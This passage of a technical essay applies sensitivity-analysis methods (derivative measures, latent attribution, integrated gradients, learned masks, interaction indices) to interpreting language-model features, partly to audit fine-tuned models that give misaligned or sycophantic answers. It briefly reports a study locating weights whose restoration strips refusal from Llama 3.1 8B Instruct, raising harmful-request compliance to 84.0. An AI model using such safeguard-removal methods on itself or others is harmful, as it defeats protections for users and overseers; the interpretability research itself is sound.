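Analysts now average the absolute values, which prevents the cancellation. They still compute the standard deviation from the signed effects, as *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains, because it measures how much an input's effect varies from place to place. If the standard deviation is small compared with the mean absolute effect, the input acts almost linearly. If it is large, the input either has a curved effect or interacts with other inputs, and the standard deviation alone doesn't distinguish the two. In the table,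 $X_2$ has the largest standard deviation even though it doesn't interact with any other input.

The table also shows a limit of the repaired method. $X_2$ has the largest mean absolute effect and the smallest total index, because its term rises and falls steeply without ever taking $Y$ very far. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, warn that rankings by average derivatives resemble rankings by total index only when the model is linear or nearly so. What they can offer for other models is a bound. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then

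$$T_i \le \frac{1}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\; E\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

If an input's squared derivative is tiny on average, its total index must be tiny too, so it is safe to fix that input at a constant value. A large average doesn't show whether the total index is large, because the average only sets an upper bound on the index. For the test function, after adjusting for the wider range of its inputs, that bound is above 2.8 for all three, which is uninformative because a total index can't exceed 1.

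Derivatives have a great advantage for neural networks because the computation they require hardly depends on the number of features. Kucherenko and Iooss note that the adjoint method finds the derivatives for all inputs at once, with at most four to six times the computation needed to evaluate the function. By contrast, even Morris's method would need about 21 million runs for ten repetitions on the 2.1 million latents in GPT-4o's dictionary.

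### OpenAI's latent attribution

This is how Dupre la Tour and Mossing were able to score every latent in a dictionary of about two million. They start from mean ablation. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, in a middle layer, and let $d_i$ be the direction of latent $i$. They ignore the part of the SAE that computes the latent's own activation and use the projection $z = a_t \cdot d_i$, which measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. The ablation replaces $z$ with $\bar{z} = \bar{a} \cdot d_i$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The effect on a completion $C$ is

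$$\Delta L = L(\bar{z}) - L(z)$$

where $L$ is the log-loss of $C$, which is higher when the model finds $C$ less probable. A positive result means that the latent was supporting the completion.

To avoid a separate run for each latent, they use a first-order Taylor approximation, which multiplies the slope by the size of the change:

$$\Delta L \approx -(z - \bar{z})\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. For example, if the slope along a latent's direction is $-0.02$ and the projection is 3 above its average, the score is 0.06. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of the whole completion, ablating the latent at that token should multiply the probability by $e^{-0.06}$, a reduction of about 6%.

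A latent gets a high score only if it has both a steep slope and an unusual level of activity. Ranking by slope alone would favour latents that could make the model write the completion, whether or not they were active on the prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing want to find the latents that did contribute, so they also recommend scoring completions that the model itself wrote.

They average the score over all the tokens in the prompt. They then compute the same average for a completion $C'$ that the model gave to the same prompt without showing the behaviour, and subtract it from the first. This largely cancels the score of a latent that makes both completions more probable, perhaps because it represents their shared topic. Finally, they average the differences over many pairs of completions.

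The health case study described earlier used 35 pairs. A second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validates a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Both studies tested the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering each one, suppressing it in the model with the problem and amplifying it in a separate model without the problem. GPT-5 graded the new answers for the health model.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran the same tests on the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models, the ranking Wang and colleagues had used. In both case studies, the latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect. Ranking by activity difference also requires a second, well-behaved model for comparison, while attribution needs only the model under investigation. They expect attribution's advantage to grow after broader fine-tuning, when many latents will change for reasons unrelated to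 the behaviour.

Surprisingly, of the latents listed in the two case studies, the same one had the largest effect in both. Amplifying it produced the 53% increase in misalignment already mentioned and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. This latent, labeled the "provocative" feature, activates most on long-form political argument, and steering with it makes the model write aggressive and inflammatory answers.

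These tests are good evidence that attribution finds features that influence a behaviour, but weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. Amplifying a latent in another model shows what it can do at a strength the investigator chose, whereas the score estimates its effect at its actual strength. Suppressing the latent in the original model comes closer to measuring that effect. Testing only the top 100 latents cannot show how many influential ones the approximation missed.

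### Saturation

The approximation is good only if the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's actual value and its replacement. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that it works poorly on the plateau of a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

Suppose the behaviour score is $\sigma(x)$, where $x$ is the feature's value, and we want to predict the effect of changing $x$ from 8 to 0. The slope at 8 is $\sigma(8)(1 - \sigma(8)) \approx 0.000335$. Multiplying by the distance of 8 gives a predicted change of about 0.003. The true change is $\sigma(8) - \sigma(0) \approx 0.5$, nearly 190 times larger. The feature gets almost no credit, even though it is solely responsible for the high score, because its value is so far above what a high score requires.

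The gradient can also overestimate an effect. At $x = 0$ the slope is 0.25, so extrapolating linearly to $x = 8$ gives an increase of 2, although the score can never exceed 1.

Sigmoids arise here because the probability of choosing one token over another is a sigmoid of their logit difference. Using log-loss doesn't help when the model already gives its answer a probability near 1. If the logit difference is 8, the log-loss has the same tiny slope, and the gradient again predicts a change of about 0.003 when the true increase is 0.69. Using the logit difference avoids this plateau, but a network has many others inside it, such as those in the softmax that sets how much attention each token gets. The prompts in OpenAI's case studies probably reduced the problem somewhat, since the model sometimes answered each of them well and sometimes badly, so neither kind of answer was certain.

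### What integrated gradients repairs

Integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the straight line from the replacement values $x'$ to the actual values $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

With a single input this is exact, because integrating the slope gives the total change. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a few steps. In the sigmoid example, ten evenly spaced steps ending at 8 give 0.40, and thirty give 0.47, against a true value of 0.50. Each step requires its own gradient, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

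Integrated gradients moves all the features together along a straight line between their actual and replacement values, and divides the total change in the output among them. The scores add up to the difference that replacing every feature would make, which is a useful check. But a feature's score may differ from the effect of ablating that feature alone, because of the joint effects covered in the next section. The scores also depend on the replacement values.

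### Learned masks

One way to find a set of features that is enough to sustain a behaviour is to search for it directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a score for each component of a network. At every training step, their method draws a random number $k$ and turns the scores into a mask of weights between 0 and 1, one per component, that add up to $k$. It blends each component's activation with the activation from a contrasting prompt, keeping more of the original where the weight is high, and then adjusts the scores to favour the original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the method produces a ranking of components meant to work for sets of any size, with each set nested inside the next larger one.

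To compare orderings, they keep the top-ranked components, replace all the others with their values from the contrasting prompt, and measure what fraction of the logit difference remains. Their main measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of this fraction against the proportion of components kept. A random ordering scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because replacing components that favoured the wrong answer increases the logit difference beyond its original value. A second measure, compactness, records how often the right answer still has a higher logit than the wrong one, and gives much more weight to small sets of kept components.

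The table compares three methods. The results for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) are averages over 12 combinations of task and model. The results for SAE latents are averages over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | CPR, whole components | Compactness, whole components | CPR, SAE latents | Compactness, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
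| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 5.8 | 0.47 |

The first row uses the same kind of approximation as OpenAI's, but with a contrasting prompt instead of the average. It does poorly on whole components, and integrated gradients corrects most of the error. Performance also varied much between tasks. In a further test on whole components in Llama, the plain gradient almost matched integrated gradients on four grammar tasks, with a CPR between 1.10 and 1.26. On four arithmetic tasks its CPR was 0.14, slightly worse than a random ordering, and validating the method on grammar would not have revealed this failure.

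The learned ordering scores by far the best on CPR, partly because its training objective is very close to what CPR measures. On compactness, it ties with integrated gradients for whole components and does worse for latents. When Arora and colleagues drew small values of $k$ more often, its compactness for latents rose to 0.58, just above integrated gradients, but its CPR fell to 3.7. The best method therefore depends on whether the investigator wants a very small set that preserves the answer or sets of every size that preserve the answer's strength.

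Arora and colleagues also tried exact patching, replacing each whole component separately and measuring the effect directly. It did worse than the learned ordering on all 12 combinations, by an average of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for integrated gradients. Measuring single changes more accurately is therefore not enough. Exact patching handles saturation in one component, but it measures each component while all the others are intact, whereas the test removes many at once.

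They found a similar contrast for refusal when they scored a model's weights instead of its features. They looked for the 1% of weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that, when restored to their values before instruction training, would stop the model refusing harmful requests. Restoring the weights chosen by a learned mask raised the model's score for complying with such requests from 2.6 to 84.0 and lowered its score for following ordinary instructions only slightly, from 74.7 to 71.7. Restoring the weights chosen by a version of integrated gradients raised compliance to 59.5 but cut instruction-following to 47.5, because the method had not separated weights that mattered for refusal from weights that mattered for other things.

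### Every prompt as a new starting point

Saltelli and colleagues' geometric objection assumes a fixed centre, so it applies fully to an attribution score from a single prompt. It does not apply to an average over 35 pairs of completions, because each prompt puts all the features at new values and the slopes are measured from there. Saltelli and colleagues classify Morris's method as global because it samples effects at many locations, and by that standard averaged attribution is global too. Averaged attribution also improves on Morris's method in one respect, since its starting points are combinations of activations that real prompts produce.

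But it covers only the prompts in the sample. Morris's method draws its starting points from the whole range of every input, while the pairs in OpenAI's case studies come from prompts that investigators chose because the model answered them sometimes well and sometimes badly. A feature that causes misaligned answers only in other kinds of conversation could not have scored highly.

Averaging over more starting points doesn't fix saturation either. Suppose the feature in the sigmoid example has a value of 8 on 90% of prompts and 1 on the rest. The average predicted change is about 0.02, while the average true change is about 0.47. The prompts off the plateau give useful estimates, but there are too few of them to correct the average. Averaged gradients resemble Morris's method but are worse in this respect, because Morris's large steps would have crossed the plateau.

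Dupre la Tour and Mossing average signed scores, as Morris originally did. This is reasonable if the overseer wants to know the overall effect of suppressing a feature, since its helpful and harmful effects would offset each other. But it is a mistake for deciding which features to ignore, because a latent that scores $+0.3$ on half of the pairs and $-0.3$ on the other half averages zero and would rank below a latent that scores $+0.05$ on all of them.

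Reporting the mean absolute score and the standard deviation across pairs would reveal such latents with almost no extra computation, because the investigator has already computed a score for every pair. The effect of a latent with a large standard deviation depends on the prompt, and a good next test would be an exact ablation on the prompts where its score is highest and lowest.

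## Interactions between features

A feature's effect may change from prompt to prompt because it depends on other features. For example, a latent for bank robbery might make an answer harmful only if a latent for giving advice is also active. The first-order and total indices can show that a feature interacts with others, but not which ones. To identify them, analysts split the function into separate effects.

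### The variance decomposition

Suppose the inputs are independent. The Hoeffding-Sobol' decomposition, which Mazo and Tournier (2024) explain in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, starts from the average output. It then adds what each input explains alone, and what each pair explains beyond that:

$$f_0 = E[Y], \qquad f_i = E[Y \mid X_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = E[Y \mid X_i, X_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0$$

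The term for a larger group is likewise the average output given the values of all its inputs, minus the terms for every smaller group inside it. The terms add up to $Y$ exactly because the last one, for all the inputs together, is $Y$ minus all the other terms.

The test function used earlier, $Y = \sin X_1 + 5\sin^2 X_2 + 0.1\,X_3^4 \sin X_1$, has a constant of 2.5 and only three other terms:

$$f_1 = 2.95 \sin X_1, \qquad f_2 = 5\sin^2 X_2 - 2.5, \qquad f_{13} = 0.1\,(X_3^4 - 19.5)\sin X_1$$

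The average of $X_3^4$ is about 19.5, so part of the product $0.1\,X_3^4 \sin X_1$ depends on $X_1$ alone. Only the part that comes from $X_3^4$ deviating from that average is an interaction.

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. Take two different terms. At least one of them contains an input that the other lacks. If we average their product over that input, the result is zero, because one factor averages to zero and the other doesn't change. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add:

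$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_{A} V_A, \qquad V_A = \mathrm{Var}(f_A)$$

where $A$ runs over all groups of inputs. The argument fails for correlated inputs, because averaging over one input would then shift the others.

Each index is a sum of these terms, divided by the total variance. The first-order index of an input includes only that input's own term. The closed index of a group includes every term whose inputs all belong to the group, and the total index of an input includes every term in which it appears. In the test function, $V_{13}$ is 31% of the variance and counts towards the total indices of both $X_1$ and $X_3$.

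### How the Shapley effect divides an interaction

The Shapley effect comes from a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing the value of a game among its players. Like the target Shapley effect described earlier, it is the average increase in a group's closed index when an input joins the group, taken over all orders in which the inputs can be added.

With independent inputs, an interaction among $k$ inputs enters the closed index only when the last of the $k$ joins the group. Each of them is equally likely to come last, so each gets an equal share:

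$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \sum_{A \ni i} \frac{V_A}{|A|}$$

For the test function this gives 0.556 for $X_1$, 0.288 for $X_2$ and 0.156 for $X_3$, which add up to one.

The first-order index leaves interactions out and the total index counts them in full, so $S_i \le Sh_i \le T_i$. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) credits this "bracketing property" to the statistician Art Owen and lists the axioms from which Shapley derived his rule. The shares must add up to the whole, two players who contribute equally to every group must get equal shares, and the shares in two games must add when the games are combined. These axioms make the division fair, but they don't require the shares to reflect how the inputs work together.

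### AND, OR and XOR

Two features that are each either on (1) or off (0) are enough to show the difference. Suppose each is on half the time, independently of the other. The behaviour score is 1 if both are on (AND), if at least one is on (OR), or if exactly one is on (XOR). Writing $c_i = X_i - \tfrac12$, the decompositions are

$$\text{AND} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 c_1 + \tfrac12 c_2 + c_1 c_2$$

$$\text{OR} = \tfrac34 + \tfrac12 c_1 + \tfrac12 c_2 - c_1 c_2$$

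$$\text{XOR} = \tfrac12 - 2\,c_1 c_2$$

Each $c_i$ has variance $1/4$, so $\tfrac12 c_i$ has variance $1/16$, and $c_1 c_2$ also has variance $1/16$. For AND and OR, the three terms contribute equally to a total variance of $3/16$. For XOR, all the variance comes from the interaction. These decompositions are also the functions' Fourier expansions, which computer scientists use to study functions of binary inputs. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Hoeffding and Fourier decompositions coincide for independent fair inputs.

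| Function | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Score with both on | After removing either one | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three functions have the same Shapley effects. The first-order and total indices separate XOR from the others, but no variance-based index separates AND from OR, whose decompositions differ only in the constant and the sign of $c_1 c_2$. Variance squares that sign away. (The numbers also depend on how often the features are on.)

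When both features are on, ablating either one destroys the behaviour if the behaviour requires both (AND), but changes nothing if either is enough (OR). In the OR case, ablating the features one at a time therefore makes both look unimportant.

Gradients have the same problem. If we extend OR to intermediate values as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, its slope with respect to each feature is zero when both are fully on. Integrated gradients, moving from both off to both on, gives each feature 1/2, so both get credit even though either could be removed without changing the output. But it also gives each feature 1/2 under AND, so an overseer with only those scores couldn't tell whether suppressing one feature would turn the output off.

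Starting with both features off reverses the pattern, because turning on one feature is then enough for OR but has no effect for AND. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to classify the connections in a circuit, a set of components that carries out a task. The removal test replaces activations in a normal run with activations from an altered prompt, and the restoration test puts the normal activations back into a run on the altered prompt. Connections that matter only in the removal test belong to AND gates, those that matter only in the restoration test belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both have additive effects. If the two tests use mismatched thresholds, they misclassify some additive connections. Chen and colleagues find that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often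 link paths for different functions that are all necessary.

OpenAI's two steering tests differ in much the same way. Suppressing a latent in the misaligned model is a removal test, and amplifying it in a well-behaved model is roughly a restoration test. If either of two latents could sustain the misalignment alone, suppressing one would seem to have little effect, while amplifying it would seem to have a large one. This pattern would tend to reverse if both latents were necessary. Investigators who run both tests should therefore compare the two results for each latent before averaging them or keeping only the larger.

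### What interaction indices add

An interaction index gives a score to a pair or a larger group of features and keeps the sign. Let $\nu(T)$ be the behaviour score when the features in a set $T$ keep their activations and all others take their replacement values. For features $i$ and $j$, the basic quantity is

$$\Delta_{ij}\,\nu(T) = \nu(T \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T \cup \{j\}) + \nu(T)$$

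This is how much more the two features contribute together than separately when the features in $T$ are also present. With only two features, $T$ is empty and the value is $+1$ for AND, $-1$ for OR and $-2$ for XOR. Borgonovo and colleagues call a positive value synergistic and a negative one antagonistic. A negative value is a warning to an overseer that one feature may compensate for the loss of the other.

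With more than two features, the result depends on $T$, so an index has to average over the possible sets. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set the same weight. Most sets contain about half of the features, so this index mainly describes the model with about half of its features missing. The Shapley interaction index gives every size of set the same total weight, so sets with nearly all or nearly none of the features count for more. If a behaviour requires four features at once, each pair among them has a Shapley interaction of 1/3 and a Banzhaf interaction of 1/4.

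Positive and negative interactions can cancel in these averages. Suppose the score is 1 when an odd number of three features are on. Any two of them have an interaction of $-2$ when the third is off and $+2$ when it is on, so both pair indices are zero even though every feature matters. An interaction index for the group of three would detect this, but the number of groups grows quickly. Sixteen features have 120 pairs and 560 triples, and the 2.1 million latents in GPT-4o's dictionary have about 2.2 trillion pairs.

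### Estimating interactions

When a model has few inputs, analysts can estimate every term. Mazo and Tournier did this for a model of what determines whether a cell survives or dies in one of two ways. It has 12 uncertain inputs and therefore 4,095 terms, and estimating them took about 4.1 million model runs. They also computed confidence intervals. For two of the three outputs, the interaction between two of the inputs ranked fourth among the terms, but with these intervals they could not distinguish it from zero.

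With more features, researchers measure $\nu(T)$ for randomly chosen sets and estimate the interactions from those measurements. One approach uses every measurement to estimate every interaction, which is fast but noisy. Another fits a regression with a coefficient for each interaction, which is accurate but needs many measurements. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxySHAP, which is meant to combine the advantages of both. It trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the score from which features are present, then calculates the trees' interactions exactly.

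Trees suit this task because two features can interact in a tree only if they appear on the same path from the root to a leaf, which rules out most pairs. The trees' outputs may still differ from the network's. ProxySHAP can estimate the interactions in these errors and add them to the trees' interactions, but for groups of $k$ features the variance of this correction can grow as $n^{k-1}/m$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of measured sets. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than the best earlier methods with both few and many measurements.

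### Whether the effects of SAE latents add up

An SAE reconstructs an activation as a sum of latents, but the rest of the network is non-linear, so the latents' effects on behaviour may not add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far these effects are from additive. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents at one layer and token, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They recorded the behaviour score for 384 subsets, fitted a model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128.

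Their main measure is the share of the score's variance that the best additive model can't explain. When each latent has an independent 50% chance of removal, this equals one minus the sum of the first-order indices, which is the combined share of all interactions. At the later layers they mainly studied, the median share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across three models and six simple behaviours, such as copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject.

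Interactions are small partly because of the latents themselves. When Ma and colleagues rotated the same 16 contributions into arbitrary directions with the same sum, the interactions were larger in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the share due to interactions rose from 2% to 12%.

Interactions were usually larger at early layers, where more of the network remains to combine the latents. At the earliest layers tested in the same three models, they accounted for 11% to 28% of the variance on three of the behaviours. Name copying in Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with interactions growing from 20% to 26% of the variance with depth. Pairs typically explained 71% to 86% of the interaction variance at the latest layers, but only 34% to 69% at the earliest. Adding pairs to the model improved its ranking of held-out subsets in all 18 main combinations.

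Steering gave very different results. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions, each for a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this only to 39%. Adding these terms raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 for law. Some of the non-additivity may come from the score, because accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another, and such thresholds create interactions. Some may come from the directions acting at different layers, so that one changes what the next acts on. Either way, an overseer who planned to suppress a behaviour by steering several latents at once would have to test that combination directly.

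Single ablations can mislead even though the interactions in the removal experiments are small, because the variance is averaged over subsets that are missing about half of the latents. Suppose the behaviour score is the number of latents kept, up to a maximum of 12 out of 16. A random subset almost never contains more than 12, so an additive model explains 99.6% of the variance and gives each latent an effect of about 0.98. But when all 16 are present, removing up to four changes nothing, so ablating latents one at a time gives each an effect of zero.

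Ablating each latent while a random set of other latents is also ablated would avoid this mistake. The average effect over these random sets is the Banzhaf value, the single-feature counterpart of the Banzhaf interaction. Because this value describes a model already damaged by the other ablations, it complements the effect in the intact model but does not replace it.

### Dictionaries with products of latents

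Whether two latents interact also depends on what the dictionary contains. An ordinary SAE can represent Starbucks with a latent of its own, or with one latent for stars and another for coffee. In the second case the sum of the two directions cannot distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, extend the reconstruction with products of latents:

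$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, d_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k} f_i f_j f_k\, d_{ijk}$$

Storing a separate direction $d_{ij}$ for every pair would be impractical, so PolySAE builds all of them from a small shared set. For GPT-2, this adds only about 3% more parameters.

Koromilas and colleagues tested how well a single latent could classify texts by properties such as language or topic. Across four models with up to two billion parameters, PolySAE's latents scored about 8% higher on average, with about the same reconstruction error. The strength of a learned interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two latents were active together (correlation 0.06), so the products don't merely reflect common pairs.

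Only about 292,000 of roughly 50 million candidate feature pairs in GPT-2 (0.6%) had an interaction of noticeable strength. A language model rated 70,000 pairs for how well the interaction matched a combination of the pair's two concepts, and 12% scored above 0.9.

Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards combined concepts. For example, adding PolySAE's latents for Canada and oil led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. However, the experiment added only the two individual directions, $d_i + d_j$, not the interaction direction $d_{ij}$. It shows that training with products gives better individual directions, but doesn't directly test whether the products affect behaviour. PolySAE's interactions describe how latents combine to form an activation, while Ma and colleagues measure how latents combine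 to affect the output, and one can occur without the other.

### Self-repair after ablation

Researchers found the best-known interactions in language models when ablations did less damage than expected. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, across model sizes and families. The repair was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no later attention or MLP layer to compensate for them, so part of the effect had to come from something else, such as the rescaling step.

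A standard example uses GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that compensate for the loss of the name movers. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

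Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of its own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Their solution is to measure each component's effect twice, before and after removing a chosen set $S$, and to rank components by how much the effect has grown. For component $u$, the change in its effect is

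$$\delta_{u \mid S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

where $\delta_u$ is the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model, $\delta_{u\mid S}$ is its effect after removing $S$, and $I$ is the part of a joint ablation's effect that smaller ablations don't explain. Two measurements therefore capture the combined effect of every interaction between $u$ and the removed set, without estimating them separately. In the OR example, removing the second feature has no effect at first and an effect of 1 after removing the first feature.

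With the three name movers as $S$, this method ranks a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, this method's figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not on damage in general.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most self-repair happens because ablating a component also removes an opposing effect that was already active, not because a backup component switches on. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head always subtracts a third of whatever the first one wrote, so the score is 2. Ablating the first head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. This looks as if another component had repaired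 a third of the damage, even though none switched on.

To tell these explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values towards their values for the opposite answer, and measured how much other components contributed at each step. A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight's should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 components, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

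This is good evidence that much apparent repair is already present in the intact model, although the main experiment covers one task at a single token. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two changes in Pythia-410M as researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, and backup heads contributed more. But cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, so that response can't be explained entirely by backup heads that read the retrieval heads' output directly and offset it.

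A counterweight works against the behaviour in the intact model, so it can appear in an ordinary attribution with a negative score, and an investigator who looks only at the highest-scoring features will miss it. A dormant backup has a score near zero and will appear only after the investigator has removed something else.

### Whether single-feature rankings are enough

Interactions may be manageable. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, single effects and pairs together usually explained almost all the variance at late layers. Few of PolySAE's pairs had noticeable interactions, and counterweights respond nearly linearly. A few terms can also explain most of the variance in a simulation model. For the least variable output of Mazo and Tournier's cell model, four single effects and three pairs out of 4,095 terms accounted for more than 85% of the variance. If this is typical, investigators can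 estimate the important interactions from a modest number of joint ablations.

But the results most favourable to additivity come from testing 16 latents at a time, on short tasks with one correct next word. Interactions also grew as Ma and colleagues included more latents. For number comparisons in the small model Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance due to interactions rose from 4.6% with six latents to 8.7% with 20. A full answer to a question about making money quickly involves many more latents over many tokens, and the steering results show how quickly additivity can fail.

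Even if most interactions are weak, the few strong ones may be concentrated where they distort a feature ranking most. A model has backups for a behaviour only if several components support it, and those are the components an overseer wants to find. GPT-2's name movers are central to their task, yet ablating all three removes only 11% of the logit difference. A low score from single ablations is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. A high score is stronger evidence that the feature matters, but it doesn't show that suppressing the feature will remove the behaviour.

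Single-feature scores are still the only practical way to screen millions of latents, so joint tests for interactions should follow that screening. Measuring all 4,950 pairs among the top 100 latents is feasible for a few prompts. Ablating the top latents together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects takes even less computation. A joint effect larger than the sum suggests that some latents in the group can compensate for the loss of others, while a smaller one suggests that several latents act in sequence or are all necessary.

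Finding backups outside the top 100 requires a second ranking, computed while the top latents are ablated. A gradient approximation can produce this ranking without millions of separate ablations. Gong and colleagues used one to compare attention heads' scores before and after removing the name movers, and they ranked backup heads correctly 94% of the time, nearly matching the exact method. But GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads. In a dictionary with millions of latents, the scores of many more irrelevant features could rise by chance, so an investigator would still have to confirm the highest-ranked candidates by ablating them directly.

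## Correlated inputs in sensitivity analysis

The decomposition in the previous section requires independent inputs, and features that a network computes from the same prompt rarely are independent. Iooss and Prieur use an example that is small enough to show everything that goes wrong:

$$Y = X_1$$

A model has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with correlation $\rho$. Each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output depends only on $X_1$. For example, $X_1$ could be a fraud latent that makes answers harmful, and $X_2$ a money latent that tends to be active on the same prompts but has no effect on the answer. $X_2$ is called an exogenous input because the model does not use it, though it may be correlated with inputs the model does use. The numbers below are for $\rho = 0.9$.

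### What correlation breaks

The usual recipe for the decomposition begins with the average of $Y$ given each input alone, which is $X_1$ for the first input and $\rho X_2$ for the second. The interaction term is whatever remains:

$$f_1 = X_1, \qquad f_2 = \rho X_2, \qquad f_{12} = Y - f_1 - f_2 = -\rho X_2$$

These terms still add up to $Y$, but $X_2$ now has its own effect and an "interaction" that cancels it. Because the terms are also correlated with each other, their variances sum to $1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62$ rather than 1, the variance of $Y$. Subtracting the two first-order indices from the closed index of the pair doesn't give a valid share for the interaction either, because the result, $1 - 1 - 0.81 = -0.81$, is negative. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that Sobol' indices of dependent inputs can't be interpreted as percentages of variance.

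| Index | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | $1$ | $\rho^2 = 0.81$ | 1.81 |
| Total | $1 - \rho^2 = 0.19$ | $0$ | 0.19 |
| Shapley effect | $1 - \rho^2/2 = 0.595$ | $\rho^2/2 = 0.405$ | 1 |

When inputs are independent, first-order indices sum to at most one and total indices sum to at least one, but neither holds here. The total index of $X_1$ is also far below its first-order index, so the difference between them can't measure interactions.

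Each index can still be interpreted when inputs are correlated. The first-order index of $X_2$ is 0.81 because learning $X_2$ would remove 81% of the variance of $Y$. The total index of $X_1$ is 0.19 because 19% of the variance would remain if we knew $X_2$ but not $X_1$. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, call the total index a deletion loss. It is zero exactly when the other inputs determine the output, whether or not the inputs are correlated.

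Deletion losses can mislead when several inputs are candidates for removal. Cho and Joseph consider $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with perfectly correlated inputs. Both total indices are zero because either input reveals the other, but removing both would lose all information about $Y$. The size of a total index also depends on the correlations, not just the model. In our example, the total index of $X_1$ would rise from 0.19 to 1 if the correlation disappeared. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) therefore rules out comparing total indices between input distributions with different correlations.

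### Full and independent indices

Mara and Tarantola's response is to rewrite the correlated inputs as independent ones. In our example we can write

$$X_1 = \rho X_2 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; W$$

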